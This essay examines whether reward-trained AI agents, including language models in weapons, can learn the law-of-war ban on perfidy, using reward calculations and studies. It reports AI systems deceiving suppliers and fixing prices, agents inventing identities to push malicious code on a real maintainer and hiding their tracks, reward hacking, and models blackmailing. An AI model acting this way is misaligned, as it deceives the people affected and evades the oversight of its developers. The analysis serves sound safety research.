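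A language model that pursues profit does not inevitably cheat, since models under the same pressure have behaved differently. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had largely given up the deceptive tactics of earlier models, but that they returned in Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. In a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices.

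### False identities on the live internet

A model that lies in a simulation may only be bluffing, as a poker player does, but in July 2026 agents tried to deceive real people. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations.

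In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

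Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 9 of its 43 runs. The other two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. The other five models took no such actions in their combined 44 runs. These rates are rough because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task; nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. The agent invented colleagues even though this was not on a list of permitted actions, which illustrates the earlier point that an agent able to write its own text is not limited to actions listed in advance.

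AISI's own choices made the incident more likely. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task, though agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. Including it might have helped, as the prompt about de-escalation did in the wargame.

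It is also unclear whether the agent knew that the people were real. AISI calls the evidence mixed and is still analysing it. The agent covered its tracks, which suggests it knew that others would object, but it might have done the same if it thought the whole affair was an exercise. In that case, the incident would be weaker evidence of deliberate wrongdoing. A military would still have reason to worry, because its agents would practise in simulators before going to war and might mistake a real battle for another exercise.

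The incident shows that a language model told only to solve a problem can devise a deception that relies on other people's trust, and can sustain it when someone resists. It is not perfidy, even by analogy with the legal definition, because the agent feigned an identity but did not claim protected status.

### Whether the knowledge survives training on results

All these studies tested finished models that received their goals as instructions. A weapon's developers might also train a language model on thousands of simulated battles, rewarding it for victories. The model would probably still pass an exam on the law of armed conflict afterwards, because the training wouldn't penalize it for remembering Article 37. But its conduct could change, because the training would reward whatever conduct wins.

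The duel from the beginning shows how. Against an opponent that always respects a surrender, feigning one wins 90 per cent of the time and fighting openly wins 50 per cent. Suppose that a language model controls the vehicle and, because of what it has read, feigns surrender in only one duel out of 1,000. Developers often limit how far further training can change a language model by subtracting a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. With the usual measure of departure and a penalty of strength β, the policy with the best score has

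odds of feigning surrender = original odds × e^((0.9 − 0.5)/β).

| Strength of the penalty, β | Duels with a feigned surrender after training |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 75% |
| 0.02 | almost 100% |

The model's original reluctance delays the change but does not prevent it. One feint in 1,000 duels is also more than enough for training to discover that feints work. The penalty preserves good habits only if it is strong, and a strong penalty also stops the model from learning lawful ways to win. (Whether developers can protect the rule in some better way, for example by training on the written rules themselves, is a question for the next section.)

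This is a calculation, not an observation, but two of the studies offer indirect evidence that a model's conduct can change while its knowledge remains. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 could presumably both explain why price-fixing is illegal, yet only Fable 5 proposed it in their contest. The same company trained the two models differently, but Andon Labs' comparison cannot show whether rewards for results caused the difference in conduct.

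The other evidence comes from WARBENCH, in which Li and colleagues compressed three small models by storing their internal numbers less precisely, as one might to fit them on a drone. At the strongest compression, the models' scores for tactical decisions fell by 21 to 45 per cent and their compliance with the law by 62 to 76 per cent. Compression is different from training, and these models were poor at both tasks before they were compressed. Still, if compliance is more fragile than tactical skill, a developer who checks only that a modified model still fights well could miss a loss of compliance.

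A direct experiment would test a language model before and after training it to win duels against opponents who respect surrender. It would measure whether the model can state the rule against feigning surrender, whether it recognises a violation in a description of a battle, and how often it feigns surrender itself. Training would probably make the model feign surrender more often but hardly change its ability to state the rule or recognise violations. If so, passing an exam on the law of armed conflict would be very weak evidence that a model trained this way is safe to arm.

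## Whether reward for results can teach the prohibition

In a simulated duel, an agent controlling an uncrewed vehicle drives away from its opponent. The opposing crew think they have won, so they stop firing and leave cover to follow, and the agent turns back and destroys them. In another duel, the agent halts, turns its turret away and raises a white flag. The crew stop firing, and the agent destroys them. The feigned retreat is a lawful ruse of war and the feigned surrender is perfidy, but the agent scores 1 in both duels because it destroyed the enemy.

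A score that depends only on results can't teach the agent the difference between a feigned retreat, which is lawful, and a feigned surrender, which is perfidy. Training changes the policy only through the reward, so if both feints win equally often, training favours neither. If the feigned surrender wins slightly more often, training favours perfidy. If the feigned retreat does, the agent may never commit perfidy, but only because the retreat works better, and a change in the opponent's habits could reverse that.

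This argument seems correct, but it applies only to the score. Both the agent and the simulator can detect whether the agent has raised a flag, but the reward doesn't depend on it. Designers could change the reward, the opponents or the examples the agent learns from. These changes differ in how well they work and in how much of the rule a human has to supply.

### Penalties for detected violations

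Suppose that reviewers check some of the duels and deduct points when they notice a feigned surrender. If the feint raises the agent's expected score by *g*, reviewers notice it with probability *p* and the penalty is *F*, abstaining pays only if

*pF* > *g*.

In the duel described at the beginning, open fighting wins 50 per cent of the time. The feint wins 85 per cent of the time against an opponent that respects about 93 per cent of surrenders, so *g* is 0.35. If reviewers notice one feint in 20, the penalty for a detected feint must exceed 0.35/0.05 = 7, the reward for seven victories.

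Large penalties also make the reviewers' mistakes expensive. Suppose that they mistake one feigned retreat in 100 for a feigned surrender:

| Chance of noticing a feigned surrender | Penalty needed | Average cost of each lawful feigned retreat |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | above 0.35 | 0.0035 |
| 50% | above 0.7 | 0.007 |
| 5% | above 7 | 0.07 |
| 1% | above 35 | 0.35 |

In the last row, the reviewers are as likely to penalise a lawful ruse as perfidy, so the penalty discourages both equally. Even with a 5 per cent chance of being penalised for a lawful ruse, the agent would give up any feigned retreat that raised its chance of winning by less than 7 percentage points. Such training can also reward an agent for avoiding detection, since the agent keeps the whole gain from an undetected violation.

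Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) object more generally, in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, that a reward can represent a norm only as a penalty, which a large enough gain will outweigh. A driver in a hurry may decide that a speeding fine is worth paying, and societies mostly accept this. The ban on fraud works differently, because the offender's potential gain does not count as a reason for committing it. The rule against perfidy resembles the ban on fraud, since Article 37 has no exception for important missions.

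With a penalty of 8 points and a detection rate of 5 per cent, the expected penalty for a feigned surrender is 0.4 points. That deters the agent when a victory is worth 1 point and the feint gains 0.35. If a mission is worth 3 points, the same feint gains 1.05, and the agent scores higher by using it. Even perfect detection would raise the expected penalty only to 8, less than the 10.5 points the feint would gain in a mission worth 30. Designers can raise the penalty when they see this happen in training, but they can't do so for stakes that never came up there.

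How much this matters depends on the agent. Baum and colleagues limit their argument to agents that choose actions as means to an end. A simple policy that maps observations to actions does not recalculate its score before it fires. If training has made false surrenders extremely improbable, a more important mission will not make them likelier unless the policy receives the mission's importance as an input. A language model that reasons about its orders is more vulnerable to the problem. Baum and colleagues cite an experiment by Qi and others on a model trained in environments where it could cheat for reward. When a visible grader rewarded the model for answering harmful requests that it had earlier learned to refuse, it answered 29 per cent of them, compared with 0.7 per cent before the training in those environments. The model wrote in its reasoning that it ought to refuse.

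### Enemies who stop trusting

Training could also keep scoring results but let the enemy learn from betrayal. The agent would meet the same opponents repeatedly, and after a false surrender they would become quicker to shoot at vehicles that halt. The false surrender would then lower the agent's later scores, even if no reviewer detected it.

Let *g* be the gain from a false surrender now and *l* the loss in every later engagement. Let *d* be the weight the training gives to the next engagement compared with the present one, so that the one after that has weight *d*². The total loss is

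*l*(*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …) = *ld*/(1 − *d*),

and restraint pays if *g* is smaller than this. For *g* = 0.4 and *l* = 0.05, *d*/(1 − *d*) must exceed 8, so *d* must exceed about 0.89.

Most of the training described so far falls far short of that. If an episode ends after one engagement, *d* is zero and a loss of trust cannot matter. Even if the episodes continued, the discount factor might make later engagements count for almost nothing. Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent acted 50 times per second and had a discount factor of 0.99, so each step had 0.99 times the weight of the one before. If its next fight had started a minute later, after 3,000 steps, that fight would have had a weight of about 10⁻¹³. For that weight to reach 0.89, the discount factor would have had to be about 0.99996.

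The loss *l* is also much smaller for the agent than for everyone combined. When an army stops believing in surrender, those who suffer most are soldiers who surrender sincerely, the wounded on both sides, civilians who wave white cloths, and other units of the agent's own army. A single vehicle's score includes none of their losses. Suppose that the full loss per engagement is 0.5 and only a tenth of it falls on the agent. If the score counted all of it, restraint would score higher whenever *d* exceeded about 0.44. But somebody would have to decide to count it, and to estimate how many victories a sincere surrender elsewhere is worth.

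An agent trained this way would learn something close to the practical reason for the rule, but not the rule itself. An enemy who has fallen for a feigned retreat becomes wary of retreats too, so the training would discourage lawful ruses whenever they damaged the enemy's trust as much as perfidy did. And if the agent could tell that a campaign was about to end, its best plan would be to behave honestly until the last engagement and then betray the enemy, because losing the enemy's trust would no longer matter.

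Designers could also train the agent against opponents who never trust a surrender, like the ruthless defenders suggested for training the drone. Results alone would then teach the agent not to feign surrender, which is an exception to the pessimistic argument. But the agent would abstain only because the tactic fails in training, so retraining it against an enemy who obeys the law could bring the tactic back.

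### Labelled cases and lawful examples

People could show the agent what is allowed instead of scoring its results. They could label past operations as lawful or perfidious and train it to tell them apart, or have it imitate officers who obeyed the law. Kwik and Wiese similarly propose specifying which identities a cyber-defence agent must never imitate.

Developers have few real cases to label. Perfidy is a small part of the history of war, the documented examples mostly involve people rather than machines, and experts disagree about many of them, such as the disguised aircraft over the Caribbean. A developer could write thousands of artificial cases, but the labels would reflect the developer's understanding of the rule, including any mistakes.

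An agent trained by imitation will seldom feign surrender, because records of lawful operations contain open attacks and ruses but no false surrenders. But the records rarely show whether a commander rejected a false surrender as unlawful or never needed one. If the agent meets a situation in which only a false surrender would win, it has no example to copy. Training it further for victories would then weaken the lawful habits it had copied, as in the earlier calculation for a language model.

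An agent could also learn the signs of perfidy from labels instead of the concept. If every perfidious example involves a white flag, a red cross or a soldier pretending to be wounded, the agent could classify them all correctly with the rule "do not attack after showing one of these signs". This rule permits the robot convoy that drives like a medical evacuation, which shows none of them. It might also prevent a unit from fighting again after both sides have openly ended a truce. More examples would help with the variations that people think of, but an agent that searches for effective tactics is likely to find others.

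In *LAWS and the Law*, on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), Schieman (2022) of the US Military Academy at West Point explains why this might matter even if the agent seldom makes mistakes. He considers the reply that commanders only need machines that act lawfully, whether or not they follow a rule. He has some sympathy for it, since such machines might still behave better than human soldiers. But he argues that a machine trained on lawful actions would at best learn something very similar to the law. It might learn not to attack civilians when other things are equal, and he sees a vast moral difference between that and a categorical rule against attacking them. Inspecting the trained system can't reveal which rule it learned, so nobody can be confident that it learned the categorical one.

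Schieman's argument applies particularly well to perfidy. Much of the law of armed conflict requires judgement, and Schieman discusses how much the duty to take precautions at sea and in the air depends on the word "reasonable". A learned approximation of such a duty may be no worse than an officer's. But perfidy is prohibited however large the advantage, so an agent that resorts to it when the advantage is exceptional has learned a different rule.

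He also thought that learned systems perform badly on cases unlike their training data. This concern is less convincing for large language models, which can often apply a written rule to an unfamiliar case. They also make it possible to train an agent with the rule itself instead of a collection of examples.

### Scoring conduct against written rules

In this method, a person writes down criteria, and a language model acts as judge, reading a record of what the agent did and scoring each criterion. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the reward is then a weighted sum,

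*r* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … ,

where *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the scores for each criterion and the weights say how much each one counts.

For the duel, one criterion could be that the agent won, with a weight of 1, and another that it did not invite the enemy's trust in legal protection in order to attack, with a weight of *w*. Suppose that the enemy always respects a surrender, and that the judge detects nine in ten false surrenders and never flags an honest agent. Feigning surrender then scores 0.9 + 0.1*w* on average, and open fighting scores 0.5 + *w*, so open fighting scores higher if *w* is above 0.44. If the judge detected only three in ten false surrenders, *w* would have to be above 1.33.

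With a capable judge, these modest weights are enough, whereas the penalty had to be above 7 when reviewers noticed one feint in 20. But the agent is no longer trained on outcomes alone, because its reward also depends on the means it uses, under a second criterion that somebody had to write. The judge also interprets that criterion, so the agent learns this particular model's interpretation of the rule.

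Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained one small model on medical and scientific questions using five different judges, and found that scores varied substantially with the choice of judge alone. Averaging the judges did no better than using the best one. Results improved when they gave more weight to confident judges and left out answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. That remedy might work poorly for perfidy, because judges would probably disagree most about cases near the boundary between perfidy and ruses, which are the examples the agent most needs.

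No comparable test exists for judging perfidy. The models that Li and colleagues tested in WARBENCH sometimes recommended unlawful actions, but recognising a violation in a finished record may be easier than avoiding one under pressure. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives some support for this. It put 12 language models under pressure to meet performance targets, and they broke ethical, legal or safety constraints in 0 to 62.8 per cent of cases. Most models did so in at least 25 per cent. Some later judged their own conduct unethical, which is worrying in an agent but suggests that a model acting as a judge could penalise conduct it would engage in itself.

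The wording of the criteria also matters. The survey describes reward hacking in this method as overfitting to brittle criteria. If a criterion mentions white flags and red crosses, an agent may learn to avoid those and send a false transponder code instead, as it might with labelled cases. A criterion that uses the wording of Article 37 covers more, but the judge must then decide what counts as "confidence" and how to find "intent" in a policy.

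### Training on the rules themselves

Developers can also have a language model study the rules before they reward it for anything. The best evidence that this works comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional dilemmas in which blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime would help them reach a goal. At first, a model misbehaved in 22 per cent of tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations reduced this only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, misconduct fell to about 3 per cent.

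The explanations also carried over to different situations. A much smaller collection, in which a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, produced the same improvement. In another experiment, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent after researchers trained a model on stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should behave. Improvements from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

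For perfidy, this suggests that a weapon's developers should teach the reason for the rule along with examples of restraint. A model that has learned why signals of protection matter might recognise a false transponder code as a new version of the false white flag. But the reinforcement learning that followed the documents rewarded harmless behaviour, so it reinforced what the documents taught. Training a weapon to win against an enemy who respects surrender encourages cheating, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in such an environment.

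*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when later training contradicts rules taught earlier. The models acted as dispatchers choosing one of five trading ships for a voyage. Some were first trained on documents about a fictional Charter with seven rules. All were then trained on 8,192 examples in which following the Charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, a model trained on the Charter documents followed the Charter 90 per cent of the time.

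The researchers then repeated the experiment, replacing 164 of the practice examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured profit over the Charter. The model followed the Charter only 13 per cent of the time, although it could still describe the Charter and endorsed it about as often as before. It had also become more sensitive to the cost of following the Charter, and did so less often when the cost was higher. This is close to what Baum and colleagues mean by a norm turning into a price.

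Reading about a rule also taught models much less than practising it. In another experiment, the practice examples all followed the Charter but covered only five of its seven rules. Models learned those five fully whether or not they had read the documents. On the other two rules, reading the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 per cent in one model and from 26 to 37 per cent in another. The improvement was smaller when the documents described these two rules without showing anyone following them.

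Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. In one version of the experiment, the models answered without reasoning first. Among those that practised by copying examples, models that had read about the Charter followed it 34 percentage points more often than models that had not. Among those that practised by reinforcement learning, the difference was only 8 points. Some models that reasoned first quoted the Charter word for word and still chose the profitable ship.

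Shipping is very different from combat, and Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may not match those of leading AI companies. Still, the two studies are compatible. Written rules seem to guide a model well when the later rewards agree with them or leave the choice open, and badly when the rewards favour breaking them. A developer who teaches a model Article 37 and then rewards it for thousands of victories, some of them by false surrender, should expect it to follow the rewards rather than the rule.

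Baum and colleagues would add that their argument also applies to a written rule, because rewarded behaviour also determines how a model responds to the text. A model that accepts the rule as binding and one that follows it only when doing so is rewarded will act alike wherever someone would notice the difference. They accept that training on examples or documents assigns no penalty to a violation, but this training also lacks data on what the model does when no one would notice.

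### What a single reward can express

Two theoretical papers examine whether a suitable reward exists at all, rather than whether an agent would learn from a given one. Both concern the standard kind, a *Markov reward*, which assigns a number to the current state and action regardless of what came before.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed as a reward for each step. One example is always moving in the same direction on a grid. Always going north is acceptable, and so is always going east, but mixing the two is not. A reward for a single step cannot reflect whether that step matches the earlier ones.

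Another of their examples has the same form as perfidy. An agent makes two decisions, and three of the four combinations are acceptable. Suppose that the agent first decides whether to show a white flag and then whether to fire, and that the state at the second decision does not record whether it showed the flag. Suppose also that showing the flag earns *x* points, firing earns *y*, and the alternatives earn nothing.

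| Conduct | Total without memory | Total if the state records the flag |
|---|---|---|
| No flag, no shot | 0 | 0 |
| Flag, no shot | *x* | *x* |
| No flag, shot | *y* | *y* |
| Flag, shot | *x* + *y* | *x* + *y* − *c* |

The three acceptable combinations score equally only if *x* and *y* are both zero, and perfidy then scores zero too. Abel and colleagues point out that a reward can rank perfidy last if the acceptable combinations are allowed to score differently. Setting *x* and *y* to −1 does this, but the agent then does best by never firing. A weapon's designers want *y* to be positive, and firing after showing the flag then always scores higher than holding fire after showing it.

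If the state includes the flag, as in the last column, the reward can subtract *c* for firing while the flag is up, and any *c* larger than *y* makes firing under the flag worse than holding fire. Rewards can therefore express the prohibition on perfidy as long as the simulator keeps a record of the signal. Designers would have to store signals for as long as the enemy relies on them, including a code that a convoy transmitted an hour before it attacked.

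A commander might want an agent to put the law first and consider winning only when choosing between equally lawful policies. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that, apart from trivial cases, no single reward ranks all policies this way, because one reward can only add the objectives together with fixed weights. Suppose one policy never commits perfidy, while another does so once in a million duels and wins 1 percentage point more often. To prefer the lawful policy, the penalty for one violation must outweigh the reward for 10,000 victories. If the violation happens once in a billion duels, the penalty must outweigh the reward for 10 million, and no finite weight is enough for every case.

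This supports Baum and colleagues' claim about prices, but it has limits. Skalse and Abate note that a reward can always make one chosen policy the best if that policy is fixed and involves no randomness. Their result still matters because training in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others counts too. They add that special training methods can handle strict priorities. Baum and colleagues accept that a strict priority would stop a large gain from outweighing the norm, but say practical methods enforce it only within a tolerance, and only for violations that somebody noticed.

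Skalse and Abate also study *modal* tasks, which depend on what could have happened as well as on what did. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be *able* to return to its starting point, even if it never does. They prove that a reward can express such a task in any one known environment, but that no single reward can express it in all environments if the task really depends on what could have happened. Abel and colleagues similarly show that one reward may not work for several environments, even if each has a suitable reward of its own.

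Perfidy appears to depend partly on whether the enemy would still have held fire if the signal had no legal meaning. Designers who know how the simulated enemy decides can work this out and write a reward accordingly. But the same reward could be wrong for an enemy who decides differently. It might penalise a halt that no longer stops anyone from firing, or fail to penalise the use of a radio code that the new enemy's software treats as medical.

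### A simulator that records protection

A simulator could provide a usable signal against perfidy if it marked who and what the law protects and recorded when an agent exploited that protection. Parts of this already exist. Drinkall's wargame labels civilian targets and counts the strikes on them, and its designer could subtract those strikes from a score. The agents that flew the X-62A stayed within limits on distance and angle that a computer can measure. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a more general design, in which software determines which norms apply in a situation, taking account of different stakeholders' arguments, and converts the conclusion into a reward.

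A simulator could distinguish perfidy from lawful ruses by running each duel twice. In the second run, the enemy attacks everything it would normally spare because of legal protection, but otherwise behaves as before. The difference between the results shows how much the agent gained from that protection. A feigned surrender wins 90 per cent of duels against the lawful enemy and 20 per cent against the other, so the difference is 0.7. If the reward subtracts this whenever the agent goes on to attack, the feigned surrender earns 0.2, which is less than the 0.5 from open fighting. A feigned retreat, which is a ruse, deceives both enemies equally well, so nothing is subtracted, whereas a reward for victories alone would not distinguish between the two deceptions.

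The method also covers signals that the designers never thought to list. If random noise makes the enemy's software classify a convoy as medical, the noise stops working in the second run, because the enemy in that run fires at medical vehicles too. The designers would need a realistic model of the enemy, at least twice the computing time, and a way to avoid penalizing agents that surrender sincerely and later resume fighting lawfully. Nobody appears to have tested this on perfidy, but nothing in Abel and colleagues' results rules it out for a simulator that keeps the necessary records.

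A reward of this kind could teach an agent to abstain reliably from prohibited means in the situations that the simulator represents. But the designers would have to program the simulator to treat surrendering soldiers and medical vehicles as protected, but not retreating soldiers, and to discount victories won by exploiting this protection. The agent could not have learned either rule from a record of who won. That is not a fair reason to dismiss the approach, because soldiers also have to be taught the law of armed conflict and do not work it out from the battles they win.
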